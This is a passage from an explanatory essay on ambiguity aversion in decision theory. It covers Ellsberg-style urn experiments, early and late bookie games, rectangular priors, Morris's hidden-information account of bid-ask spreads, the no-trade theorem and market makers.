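*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022), by the same team, replaces the coin with draws from the unknown urn. The team told 27 students that they would see two draws, with replacement, before betting, and asked them to choose a bet in advance for each possible result. If g is the share of green balls, green then yellow has probability g(1 − g), and so does yellow then green. Someone who bets on green after one order and on yellow after the other therefore has an even chance of winning whenever the two draws differ. Yet 17 of the 27 students chose the 49% urn after both orders.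 A fear of changing their minds can't explain this, because they wrote down a complete plan that the experimenters would carry out. The sample is small, but few of these students seem to have found the hedge on their own.

Researchers can also introduce the hedge into an experiment by accident. They often ask participants to make several choices and pay them for one picked at random. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested how this affects ambiguity aversion. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown bag. In the control group, 84 people each picked a colour and then a bag, and half took the known bag.

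Other groups picked a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die decided which bet counted. The die serves the same purpose as Raiffa's coin. Picking the unknown bag both times gives a 50% chance of €10.20 whatever the bag holds, compared with a 50% chance of €10 for picking the known bag both times. The share who picked the known bag both times was 28.7% when the die was rolled before the choices and 25.3% when it was rolled after the draw. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined the two choices and hedged, while the other half treated each choice separately. Random choices would also have produced about 50% and 25%, but all four combinations would then have been equally common, and they were not.

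The timing of the roll made no significant difference. This is what we would expect if people were thinking about who could have rigged the bag, because the experimenters had filled it before either roll and couldn't have fitted its contents to the result.

A follow-up study with 215 people varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. Participants kept their choices hidden from him in sealed envelopes. When people made only one bet, filling the bag before or after they chose made no detectable difference, so there was little sign that anyone had been mentally tossing a coin to choose. In the groups with two possible bets, he filled the bag after the random selection, which should ruin the hedge if Nature fills the bag as unfavourably as it can. Even so, the share who took the known bag was 11 percentage points lower than with one bet. This is weak evidence (p = 0.093), partly because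 the pandemic stopped the study early.

An imaginary coin protects people only if its results are unpredictable, and these participants' choices were quite predictable. Of the 42 people in the main study's control group who bet on the unknown bag, 32 bet on blue. In Santa Barbara, 24 of the 32 who bet on the unknown box with no video and no coin option chose green. So did 24 of the 32 who had just heard how to toss a coin in their heads, though a fair coin would give a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. A hostile person filling the box who knew about this habit could have left out the green balls and beaten three-quarters of them. For such people, the known urn with 49 winners would have been a much better defence than trying to be random.

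### Dilation

Looking at a coin can undo a hedge even when nobody tossed it for that purpose. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, describe an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The two results might always match or always differ, for example. Let m be the chance that they match. Before the agent sees anything, the chance that the second toss lands heads is:

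½ × m + ½ × (1 − m) = ½

Once she has seen the first toss, the chance is m if it landed heads and 1 − m if it landed tails. Since m could be anything from 0 to 1, she has gone from a known chance of one half to no idea at all, and she knew beforehand that this would happen whichever way it landed. Statisticians call this dilation.

The equation is the same as Raiffa's, with m in place of g. An MEU agent would value a bet on the second toss at one half before she sees the first and at zero afterwards, so she may prefer not to see the first toss if she has the choice.

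### The early bookie and the late bookie

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, argue that whether she has to revalue the bet like this depends on who picks the distribution and when. In their zero-sum games, an agent plays against a bookie, who may pick any joint distribution of two variables, X and Y, from a given set. The agent observes X and then acts, and her loss depends on her action and on Y. The bookie picks the distribution either before anyone sees X (an early bookie) or afterwards (a late bookie).

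In their main example, each variable is 0 or 1, and the agent knows only that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. She predicts Y and loses one unit if she is wrong. One way to picture this is a deck of 30 cards, 20 red and 10 black, with a circle or a cross on the back of each. The bookie chooses the mark for each card. The agent sees the back of a card, names its colour, and pays him $1 if she is wrong.

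Suppose he marks the deck first and then someone draws a card at random. If the agent always says red, she is wrong a third of the time, however he marked the cards. She can't guarantee anything better, because he may have put circles on half of the red cards and half of the black ones, in which case she learns nothing from the mark. The most cautious plan is therefore to ignore the mark and say red, at an expected cost of 33 cents.

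Now suppose she makes this plan, sees a circle, and works out the worst case again. He may have put circles only on black cards, or only on red cards, so the chance that this card is red could be anything from 0 to 1. She can limit her expected loss to 50 cents by tossing a coin to choose her answer. She would do the same if she saw a cross. The plan that was best beforehand is therefore no longer best by her own standard once she sees the symbol, which is called time inconsistency.

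Tossing the coin is the right choice when the bookie moves late, after both players have seen the mark. He chooses a marked deck that contains at least one card with that mark, and someone then draws from the cards with that mark. If the agent always says red, he chooses a deck in which only black cards have that mark, and she always loses.

| Agent's policy | Worst expected loss, early bookie | Worst expected loss, late bookie |
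|---|---|---|
| Always say red | 33 cents | $1 |
| Toss a coin | 50 cents | 50 cents |

Each policy is optimal in one game and exploitable in the other. Tossing the coin wastes 17 cents against the early bookie, and saying red wastes 50 cents against the late one. Grünwald and Halpern prove a general version of this for finite problems. In an equilibrium with an early bookie, the agent follows a rule that was minimax before the observation. With a late bookie, it is an equilibrium for the agent to follow the minimax rule for the updated set. They see no real inconsistency, because the best policy for each game stays the same before and after the agent sees X. She contradicts herself only if she plans against an early bookie and then acts as if she faced a late one.

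Her mistake is to fear a different deck depending on which symbol she sees. When she sees a circle, she fears a deck with circles only on black cards, and when she sees a cross, she fears a deck with crosses only on black cards. A deck that fit both fears would have no red cards, but she knows that there are 20. A trader might be able to profit from her change of mind, but even without a trader she does worse against the early bookie.

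There is usually no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, and the agent knows only that the true distribution lies in some set. If nothing in her situation can react to what she observes, the early bookie seems the better model, and she should keep to her plan.

The late bookie also gains because the agent can't infer his choice from what she observes. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which he chooses between two distributions, which one can picture as machines. Each shows a red or blue light and then prints a 0 or a 1. Machine A shows red 99% of the time, and prints a 1 with probability 99% after red and 1% after blue. Machine B does the same with the colours swapped. If he chose the machine before the light came on, a red light almost certainly means machine A, and the agent can always predict a 1 and be wrong only about 2% of the time. If he chooses between the same two machines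 after a red light, she can't infer which one he picked, and she can do no better than be wrong half the time.

Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, independently took a similar approach. They derive different rules for updating under ambiguity from different games against a hostile Nature. They solve each game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then the earlier ones. Two agents who update differently may therefore be equally rational, because they may be playing different games.

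### A partial look at Ellsberg's ball

The same reversal occurs with Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. Suppose someone draws a ball and tells the chooser only whether it is yellow. She then chooses between bet III, which wins on red or yellow, and bet IV, which wins on black or yellow. Before the announcement, bet IV guarantees at least a 2/3 chance of winning, while bet III guarantees only 1/3.

If the ball is yellow, she wins with either bet. If it isn't, bet IV wins only on black, and there may be no black balls in the urn. Bet III wins only on red, which has a chance of at least 1/3 because there are 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones. If she can't randomise and chooses by the new worst cases, she switches to bet III. A hostile filler who foresees this puts in 60 black balls and no yellow ones, which reduces her overall chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

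She switched because she feared an urn without black balls. But such an urn has 60 yellow balls, so two times out of three the ball would have been yellow and she would have won. She counted those wins when she made her original plan but left them out of her second calculation. Switching would make sense if the filler could rearrange the non-yellow balls after the announcement and before the draw that settles the bet.

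Many economists see reversals like this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is irrational, since a rational agent should be willing to carry out her own best plan. Hill (2020), who discusses an investor facing the same pattern of payoffs in millions of dollars, replies that theorists have formalised this principle wrongly and that a better version doesn't conflict with ambiguity aversion. If the filler has already closed the urn, the objection is correct about the switch, but it isn't a reason to reject the caution that led her to choose bet IV.

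### When the order of moves doesn't matter

Sometimes an early bookie can do as much harm as a late one. This happens when the set of priors is rectangular, a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider stated in its general form in 2003. Take any member's probabilities for what the agent will observe. For each possible observation, take any member's probabilities for what follows it. If every distribution that one can assemble in this way already belongs to the set, the set is rectangular. In symbols, let C be the set, and let ⟨C⟩ contain every distribution P such that:

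- P(X) is the distribution of X under some member of C
- for every x with P(X = x) > 0, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y given x under some member of C

C is rectangular if C = ⟨C⟩. The set of marked decks is not rectangular. One deck has circles only on black cards and another has crosses only on black cards. Combining the two gives a deck with only black cards, which breaks the rule that 20 are red. A bookie who moves early therefore has to trade off what he does to the circles against what he does to the crosses. If the set were rectangular, he could prepare the worst response to each mark separately before anyone saw the card, so he would gain nothing by waiting.

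Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the agent's set of priors C is rectangular, any rule that is minimax after the observation is also minimax before it, whatever the losses. The converse holds if every prior in C also gives every observation a positive probability. The agent can then update every prior in C on what she sees and act on the worst case without ever wanting to depart from her plan.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose X is a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with Y, and the agent knows only that Y is either certain to be 0 or certain to be 1. Her set isn't rectangular, because it excludes the possibility that Y matches the coin. But she learns nothing about Y from the toss, so acting on the worst case after she sees it still fits her plan.

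An agent could make herself consistent by replacing C with ⟨C⟩, but she would then guard against designs that her opponent can't choose. In the card game, ⟨C⟩ includes decks with no red cards. She would toss a coin both before and after seeing the mark, and would pay the early bookie an extra 17 cents.

She could instead keep C and change how she updates. In *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020) consider strategies that are optimal, given the other players' strategies, at every point where a player may have to act. They show that these are the same strategies that are optimal at every such point when players update by a particular generalisation of Bayes' rule. So an ambiguity-averse player can keep to her plan without pretending that her opponent has more options than he does. Against the early bookie, for example, she can still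 say red after looking at the mark.

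## Why refuse both sides of a bet when the other party may know more?

The opponents so far could fill an urn, mark a deck or wait to see what the agent did. Many real opponents can't change the probabilities. A bookmaker can't make a horse run faster, but if he knows more than the agent, he can profit by choosing which of her bets to accept.

Take the urn of 90 balls in which a fair coin has decided whether there are 15 black balls or 45. A stranger wants to trade a ticket that pays $1 if the ball drawn is black. There is an even chance that he has looked inside. If he has, he sells when there are 15 black balls and buys when there are 45. If he hasn't, he picks a side at random. He is therefore three times as likely to sell when there are 15 black balls as when there are 45:

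- If he wants to sell, the chance of black is ¾ × 1/6 + ¼ × ½ = 1/4.
- If he wants to buy, the chance of black is ¼ × 1/6 + ¾ × ½ = 5/12.

The agent should pay him at most 25 cents for a ticket and charge him at least 42 cents for one. Between those prices, she should neither buy nor sell. This gap is a bid-ask spread, and here it comes from adverse selection, the tendency of offers to come from people who know something that makes the offer bad for the recipient.

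She is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who began with a single probability of 1/3. An MEU agent whose probability of black ranged from 1/4 to 5/12 would name the same two prices, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from these trades alone. The observer could tell them apart if the stranger had no way of looking inside, because the first agent would buy or sell at 33 cents, while the MEU agent would still refuse to do either unless she changed her set of priors.

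### The offer of a bet is evidence

The founders of subjective probability theory knew about this problem because they used bets to measure belief. Frank Ramsey thought it sound in principle to measure a person's confidence by the lowest odds he would accept, but warned in the 1920s that proposing the bet might change his opinion. Bruno de Finetti wrote in a 1964 footnote that people who accept bets against an individual may have better information than he does, and that this would lead into game theory. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti also worried that people facing a bookie would have reasons to hide their real probabilities. He later chose a different way to measure probabilities.

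Émile Borel had made a similar point about poker in 1924. A large bet suggests a good hand, so it changes the other players' judgement of who will win. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, suggests that Borel proposed game theory precisely to deal with this problem. That may be too strong, since Ethier (2021), in *A note on Bertrand's analysis of baccarat*, points out that Borel named Joseph Bertrand's earlier analysis of baccarat as his starting point.

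Morris uses these remarks to reinterpret ambiguity. He borrows Borel's definition of an event's true probability as the one on which the best-informed people agree. On this definition, someone who doesn't know the true probability lacks information that others have or could have. If she is making a real bet, the person on the other side would gain from having that information, so she has reason to be cautious if she thinks he might have it. He might simply be an expert. Morris quotes a statistics textbook by John Hartigan, who imagines someone telling a room of meteorologists that the chance of rain is 95%. If they all rush forward to bet, that person should reconsider.

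### A bet that needs two acceptances

In the urn example, only the stranger could have inside information. Morris analyses a harder case in which both sides have private information. Two people consider trading a ticket that pays $1 if a Republican wins the US presidential election of 2008. An outsider sets the price, so neither trader learns anything from it. Both traders are risk neutral.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let the buyer's prior odds be b and the seller's be c. If the ticket costs p dollars, the betting odds are o = p/(1 − p), so a price of 50 cents means betting odds of 1. The two know each other's priors and still disagree. With no private information, they would trade whenever o was between c and b.

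Each of them now privately sees a signal s between 0 and 1. If the Republican is going to win, s has density 2s, so high numbers are more likely. If not, it has density 2(1 − s), so low numbers are more likely. Given the result of the election, the two signals are independent. Someone who sees s multiplies her odds of a Republican win by the ratio of the two densities, s/(1 − s). A signal of 1/2 leaves her odds unchanged, 3/4 triples them and 1/4 divides them by three.

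The buyer and seller then decide simultaneously whether to accept, and the sale goes ahead only if both do. The buyer accepts if her signal is at or above a cut-off H, and the seller accepts if his is at or below a cut-off L.

A buyer who thought only about her own signal would accept if b × s/(1 − s) was at least o. But her decision matters only if the seller also accepts, so she should assume that he has. He does so with probability L² if the Republican is going to win and L(2 − L) if not. The ratio of the two is L/(2 − L), which is always below 1 unless he accepts on every signal. She should therefore accept only if:

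b × s/(1 − s) × L/(2 − L) ≥ o

The seller reasons in the same way. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − H² if the Republican is going to win and (1 − H)² if not, which is a ratio of (1 + H)/(1 − H). He should accept only if:

c × s/(1 − s) × (1 + H)/(1 − H) ≤ o

Solving each condition for s gives the two reaction functions, which show the best cut-off for each person given the other's:

H = 1 / [1 + (b/o) × L/(2 − L)]

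L = 1 / [1 + (c/o) × (1 + H)/(1 − H)]

There is always an equilibrium in which nobody accepts, since accepting achieves nothing if the other person refuses. If b is more than four times c, there is exactly one other equilibrium:

H = (o + 2c)/(b + o − 2c)

L = (b − 4c)/(b − 2c + bc/o)

Morris assumes that they play this one whenever it exists.

### Three to one on, at even odds

Suppose the buyer's prior odds that the Republican wins are 3, the seller's are 1/3, and the ticket costs 50 cents. She thinks the Republican has a 75% chance and he thinks 25%, so both like the price. If she considers only her own signal, she should buy when it is at least 1/4, because a signal of 1/4 reduces her odds from 3 to 1. By the same reasoning, he should sell when his signal is at most 3/4.

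In equilibrium, though, both cut-offs are 1/2. The seller accepts only on signals up to 1/2, so his acceptance multiplies the buyer's odds on the Republican by (1/2)/(3/2), or 1/3. If her own signal is 1/2, she learns nothing from it and still gives the Republican a 75% chance. But she knows the chance is only 50% if the sale goes ahead, so she is just willing to pay 50 cents.

If she used the cut-off of 1/4 against this seller, she would also buy on signals between 1/4 and 1/2. By her own prior, she would win nine of these extra bets for every 15 she lost, losing an average of 12.5 cents per bet. The mistake would be hard for her to spot, because each bet looks fair or better when she considers only what she has seen.

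Each side's caution makes the other more cautious. If she expects him to accept on any signal up to 3/4, her best cut-off is about 0.36 instead of 0.25. His falls from 0.75 to 0.64 for the same reason. His acceptance is then a worse sign for her, so her cut-off rises again, to 0.41. Both cut-offs eventually settle at 1/2. If their priors are 60% and 40%, her cut-off starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.61, 0.73 and 0.81, approaching 1, where there is nothing left to trade.

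The table below uses Morris's formulas to show how often a sale at 50 cents would go ahead for several pairs of priors.

| Buyer's and seller's priors | Sales if each considers only their own signal | Sales in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 67% and 33% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% and 25% | 53% | 19% |
| 80% and 20% | 61% | 40% |
| 90% and 10% | 80% | 75% |

The suspicion matters most when the two disagree mildly. A seller who is very confident that the Republican will lose would sell on almost any signal, so the buyer learns little from his willingness to sell. That makes him safer to bet against than a seller who is more easily persuaded.

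### Why the priors must differ by a factor of four

At the two cut-offs, both acceptance conditions hold with equality. Dividing one by the other gives:

b/c = (1 + H)/H × (2 − L)/(1 − L)

The first factor is above 2 whenever the buyer sometimes accepts (H below 1), and the second is above 2 whenever the seller sometimes accepts (L above 0). So b/c must be above 4 for any betting to take place. The betting odds o no longer appear in the equation, so changing the price can't make a trade possible.

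Each factor measures how much more strongly one person updates on the other's acceptance than the other updates on the signal behind it. At her cut-off, the buyer's signal multiplies the odds by H/(1 − H). The seller learns only that her signal was H or higher, so he multiplies his odds by (1 + H)/(1 − H), which is more than twice as much. The buyer makes the corresponding allowance for the seller's signal. Each allowance contributes a factor of more than two, so they bet only if their prior odds differ by a factor of more than four. If their priors are equally far from 50%, one must be above 67% and the other below 33%. The number four depends on these particular signal densities. For signals in general, Morris proves only that there is no betting unless b is larger than c.

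### The bid-ask spread

Now fix the buyer's signal and vary the price. If b is more than 4c, the highest betting odds at which she will buy are:

o = [(b − 2c)s − 2c]/(1 − s)

This applies if s is above 2c/(b − 2c). With prior odds of 3 and 1/3, a buyer who sees 3/4 thinks the ticket is worth 90 cents on her own information, but she will pay at most 81. If she sees 1/2, she thinks it is worth 75 cents and will pay at most 50. If she sees 1/4, she will not buy at any price, although her own signal would justify paying 50 cents. A lower price doesn't help her, because the seller will accept it only after seeing worse news about the Republican, which cancels the discount.

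She won't sell this person a ticket either. He gives the Republican a lower chance of winning than she does, so if he wants to buy at a price she likes, he must have seen something she should worry about. She therefore neither buys nor sells at prices above her maximum, a range that includes her own estimate of the odds. Morris notes that maxmin models predict this pattern.

However, the resemblance is weaker than it looks. Under Morris's formulas, an agent facing one known opponent will bet in at most one direction, because b can't be both more than four times c and less than a quarter of it. At least one end of her spread is therefore always at the extreme, where no price is good enough. To have two ordinary prices, as in the urn example, she would have to be unsure which way her opponent leans. Morris thinks the model could allow for this, provided everyone still agrees which signals make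 the event more likely, because not knowing the opponent's prior is just another kind of private information.

Better information can also make people less willing to bet. If the agent's signals become more accurate in general, her spread widens in both directions, even when the signal she receives leaves her odds on the election unchanged. Her opponent now has more reason to fear betting against her, so he accepts on fewer of his possible signals, and his acceptance is worse news for her.

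### When better odds make a bettor withdraw

A spread requires that an agent who will buy at one price must also be willing to buy at any lower price. Morris shows that this can fail when the number of possible signals is finite. In his example, the buyer's prior is 5/6 and the seller's is 1/2. Each sees either a good signal or a bad one. The good signal has a 2/3 chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 1/3 chance if it won't.

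Consider a buyer with a bad signal. On her own information, the ticket is worth 5/7 of a dollar, or about 71 cents.

| Price of the ticket | When the seller accepts | Value to the buyer if he accepts | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 71 cents | Depends on the price | 71 cents at most | No |
| 67 to 71 cents | On either signal | 71 cents | Yes |
| 56 to 67 cents | Only on a bad signal | 56 cents | No |
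| 33 to 56 cents | Only on a bad signal | 56 cents | Yes |

At 68 cents the seller would accept whatever he had seen, so she learns nothing from his acceptance and expects to gain about 3 cents. If the price drops to 65 cents, a seller with a good signal refuses, because he thinks the ticket is worth 67. If he accepts, she can infer that he has seen a bad signal too. The price is 3 cents lower, but the ticket is now worth 16 cents less to her, so she would expect to lose 9 cents by buying. She won't buy again until the price falls to 56 cents.

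With the continuous signals above, a small price change shifts the other person's cut-off only slightly, so there is no such jump. For continuous signals in general, Morris needs a smoothness condition. As a cut-off moves, the news in the cut-off signal must change by at least as large a proportion as the news in someone's acceptance. If this holds for both people's signals, their willingness to bet has the bid-ask property.

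He also shows that for any finite set of signals, the property fails for some priors. But this result depends on his assumption that people always play the equilibrium with the most betting. Between 67 and 71 cents, another equilibrium exists in which the buyer accepts only on a good signal and the seller only on a bad one. If they played that one instead, a buyer with a bad signal would buy only at 56 cents or less, and the gap would disappear. So the example doesn't prove that finite signals rule out a spread, though an agent in this position can't assume that a better price means a better deal.

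### The no-trade theorem

If the two people have the same prior, Morris's model predicts no betting. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a closely related but more general result. Suppose traders have already made every trade that would benefit them all, and then each receives private information. They may have different priors, but they agree on how likely each piece of information is in each state of the world, and none of them enjoys risk. If it is common knowledge that they all find a new trade acceptable (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then none of them prefers it to not trading. If they are strictly risk averse, they don't trade.

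The proof is by contradiction. If such a trade benefited someone and harmed nobody, the traders could have agreed beforehand to make it whenever this situation arose. That agreement would have improved on their original position, but the theorem assumes that no improvement was left. The theorem does not apply to Morris's bettors because they have had no earlier chance to bet on their different priors.

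Milgrom and Stokey give an example with a common prior. A bet pays the first bettor $1 if state A holds and the second bettor $1 if state B holds. There are five possible clues, with these probabilities:

| Clue | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The first bettor can't tell clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. The second can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the clue is 3. The first bettor knows it is 3 or 4, which makes A twice as likely as B. The second knows it is 2 or 3, which makes B twice as likely as A. Each is two-thirds sure of winning, so both would accept if they thought no further.

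It doesn't help much if each asks only whether the other would accept. When the first bettor sees that the clue is 3 or 4, he knows the second would want the bet either way, so he learns nothing from the acceptance. But if the clue were 1, the second bettor would know it and refuse. So if the first sees that the clue is 1 or 2 and the second accepts, the clue must be 2, which favours B, and the first should refuse. By the same reasoning, the second should refuse when he sees that the clue is 4 or 5. Both could then accept only on clue 3, where the states are equally likely. Each was two-thirds confident, but the bet is now worth nothing to either of them, and they will refuse it if they are even slightly risk averse. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

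The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that each bettor knows how the other's information works and trusts the other to reason equally far. An agent who simply refuses bets with strangers would make the same decision in this example without that reasoning.

### Market makers

A market maker has to offer both sides of a bet for a living. She posts a bid, the price at which she will buy a share, and an ask, the price at which she will sell one. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows that she needs a gap between the two even if she is risk neutral, has no costs and makes no profit on average. Customers arrive one at a time, and she can't tell which of them have inside information. She sets the ask at the value she will expect the share to have if the next customer buys, and the bid at the value she will expect if the next customer sells,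 so she doesn't regret a trade when someone accepts it.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. If a customer buys, there is a 60% chance that the share is worth $100, so the ask is $60. By the same calculation, the bid is $40. The market maker loses money to the insiders and recovers it from everyone else.

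The other customers need their own reason to trade, such as a sudden need for cash. Otherwise, as Glosten and Milgrom note, the no-trade theorem applies and the spread becomes wide enough to prevent all trade. The same can happen if those reasons are weak. Suppose uninformed customers will pay no more than $55 and accept no less than $45. If more than a tenth of customers are insiders, the ask must exceed $55. The uninformed buyers then leave, and anyone who still wants to buy must know that the share is worth $100. The uninformed sellers leave for the same reason. Once the market has closed, insiders no longer reveal anything by trading, so it stays closed until they leave or the news comes out another way.

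### Limits of the hidden-information explanation

Truman Bewley had already considered and rejected this explanation in a paper that circulated in 1986 and was later published as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002). He starts from the fact that people often disagree about joint decisions but rarely bet on who is right. On the Bayesian theory, two people with the same goals and information who still prefer different decisions must have different priors, so they should be willing to bet. They might refuse because each suspects the other of secretly knowing more, but Bewley finds this hard to reconcile with how fond people usually are of their own decisions.

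Morris quotes the objection in a note but doesn't answer it there. His model gives it some support. When the priors are 90% and 10%, the sale at 50 cents goes ahead three times out of four, so hidden information does little to explain why very confident people don't bet. The model also assumes that bettors know exactly how good each other's signals are, but someone who overrates her own judgement may treat the other person's signal as worthless. She would then accept on everything from 1/4 upwards in the main example. Hidden information better explains why people refuse to bet when they disagree mildly and respect each other's knowledge.

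Bewley instead proposes that people have a set of probability distributions and stay with the status quo unless a change is better under every distribution in the set. Two such people will bet on an event only if the lowest probability that one assigns to it is above the highest that the other assigns. If one thinks the chance is between 50% and 70% and the other thinks it is between 40% and 60%, no price suits them both. The spread between the prices at which such a person would take each side of a bet doesn't depend on what the other party might know, unlike the spread in Morris's model. It would remain if the person were betting against a machine that took either side of any bet at a price fixed long ago.

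Morris accepts that hidden information explains less when the uncertainty is about nature, as when an entrepreneur wonders whether a new technology will work. He thinks it may still explain some caution there, because it may be a bad sign that nobody else has tried the project. He also proposes a test, which counts an agent as averse to ambiguity itself if hidden information can explain her cautious choices only by supposing that she attributes different information to the other party each time.

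Ellsberg's two-urn problem comes close to meeting that test. If someone offers to sell the agent only a bet on red from the unknown urn, she can reasonably infer that it holds few red balls, and the same reasoning applies to black. These inferences don't conflict, because they come from different offers. But in Ellsberg's problem she may bet on either colour from either urn, and Morris concedes that she can infer nothing from that offer, even though the person making it may know what the unknown urn contains and care which bet she takes. At least one colour must then have a chance of 1/2 or more on her own estimate, and she has no reason to give up a bet on that colour for a less likely prize from the known urn. Morris attributes the common preference for the known urn to a rule of thumb that usually serves people well.

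The concession doesn't cover an experimenter who stacked the urn against the colour he expected her to pick.

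## Does a Bayesian who models the opponent need ambiguity aversion at all?

A Bayesian acts on a single probability distribution and updates it as she learns. That distribution can include the possibility that the experimenter stacked the urn. Suppose she may bet on red or black from the 90-ball urn, and would put the chance of black at 35% if nobody had tampered with it. She also thinks there is a chance h that whoever filled the urn expected her to bet on black and left out the black balls. Black then wins with probability 0.35 × (1 − h), which is below the 1/3 chance of red if h exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. So a slight suspicion is enough to make her bet on red, whose odds are known. If she learns that a machine filled the urn at random, she goes back to betting on black.

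If modelling the opponent accounts for every case in which caution helps, a Bayesian who does so doesn't need ambiguity aversion against an opponent and has no reason to adopt it otherwise. The main doubt is whether she can assign sensible probabilities to what the opponent wants, knows and expects.

### Caution as a habit learned in games

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people who bet on horses, buy used cars or choose a political strategy nearly always face someone who can change the odds or knows them better. They sensibly form a rule of thumb that protects them against risks someone else can manipulate, then carry it into a laboratory where nobody can manipulate anything, and make the Ellsberg choices. On this view those choices are an understandable error, like the reluctance of economics students to ignore sunk costs, and there is no reason for a theory of rational choice to accommodate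 them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who compared this kind of accommodation to asking people for the sum of 2 and 2, getting an average answer of 4.31 and announcing that as the result.

Part of the argument comes from a 1991 textbook by the game theorist Roger Myerson, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote. Myerson observed that people usually offer bets only when they know or believe something special. An experimenter can try to offer a bet that carries no information, but this is so unnatural that subjects may respond as they would in the familiar situation it resembles, which Myerson called a "salient perturbation" of the experiment.

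Al-Najjar and Weinstein also cite an experiment that Yoram Halevy published in 2007. About 80% of his participants were averse to ambiguity, and 84% misjudged compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery and the player has to multiply the chances. Among participants who could do the multiplication, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein infer that more discerning people can tell when the rule of thumb doesn't apply. But people might also avoid two-stage chances because they find them confusing, without thinking about an opponent.

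A better argument for their view is that it predicts when people ought to be cautious. Caution in response to an opponent should depend on what he can do and what he stands to gain, while a taste for caution should be much the same whoever is on the other side of the bet. Richard Zeckhauser, whose 2006 essay on investing they discuss, thought that typical investors are too bold when the seller knows more than they do and too timid when the seller is as ignorant as they are. He advised investors to compare their knowledge with the other party's, which may be possible even when neither can estimate the odds. An investor with a fixed set of priors has no reason to make that comparison.

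Morris accepts that one can imagine a person who avoids unknown odds even when there is no opponent, but he thinks such situations are unlikely to matter economically. His view is compatible with some of this caution being a genuine taste.

### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He had been arguing with someone he calls Sir Percy, who said that he followed MEU and that no Bayesian could share his preferences. In posts on the forum LessWrong, Soares replied by describing two Bayesians who could share those preferences.

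Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and a player can pay 50 cents to call the next toss and win $1.10 if the call is right. An ordinary Bayesian who thinks the two biases equally likely expects to win 55 cents, so she plays. Paranoid Perry is certain that a hostile Nature will choose whichever bias is worse for his call, so he expects to win 44 cents and refuses. Cautious Caul thinks of the two biases as two parts of the world and cares only about what happens in the part that is worse for his call. He also refuses, though he doesn't believe in a hostile Nature. Both men maximise expected utility, Perry with an odd belief and Caul with odd values, and both do what Sir Percy does.

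So someone who shows MEU behaviour may still be a Bayesian. Soares then argues that Perry and Caul are unreasonable, and that MEU is unreasonable for the same reason. His main example is a game with two boxes, each with two drawers, A and B. The player opens one drawer without knowing which box is in front of her.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | $2 |
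| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | $10 |

An MEU agent who treats the box as ambiguous and cares only about expected money compares $3 with $2 and opens drawer A. She will almost certainly lose $1,000. A Bayesian who also cares only about expected money opens drawer B unless she thinks the probability of box 1 is above 5/6.

The example corrects a common misreading of MEU. The rule evaluates an option by the worst of several averages and does not guard against bad outcomes within any of them. Soares concludes that someone who fears a ruinous loss should put that fear in her utility function. If losing $1,000 is that bad, drawer A has a low expected utility in either box, and she will avoid it under either rule. The example is weaker as a criticism of using MEU against a designer. If a hostile person picks the box after predicting the drawer,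 drawer A really is a dollar better on average.

Soares agrees about that case, saying that when there is an adversary he will be as defensive as Perry and do just as well. He objects that Perry remains certain that Nature is hostile, however often it turns out to be neutral, and so misses good bets that a Bayesian would take. This is fair criticism of an agent whose set of priors never changes. An MEU agent who narrows her set as evidence comes in would also start to take those bets, though Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula doesn't specify how to narrow it.

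### Objections to relying on one prior

*Economics and Philosophy* published Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009) together with several replies. Much of the exchange concerns what happens when information arrives in stages, but three replies also bear on whether game theory is enough.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, doubts that misapplied heuristics explain Ellsberg's pattern. Experimenters have confirmed the pattern in several countries and among people of different ages and backgrounds, and he finds it hard to believe that nearly all of these people were confused or paranoid. This isn't decisive, because if a heuristic is useful everywhere, we should expect people everywhere to misapply it. His better point relies on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own test, which counts a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone has explained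 the analysis to her. On that test, a person who fully understands that nobody rigged the urn, and still prefers the known odds, has made no mistake. Savage himself seems to have fit this description when Ellsberg last questioned him.

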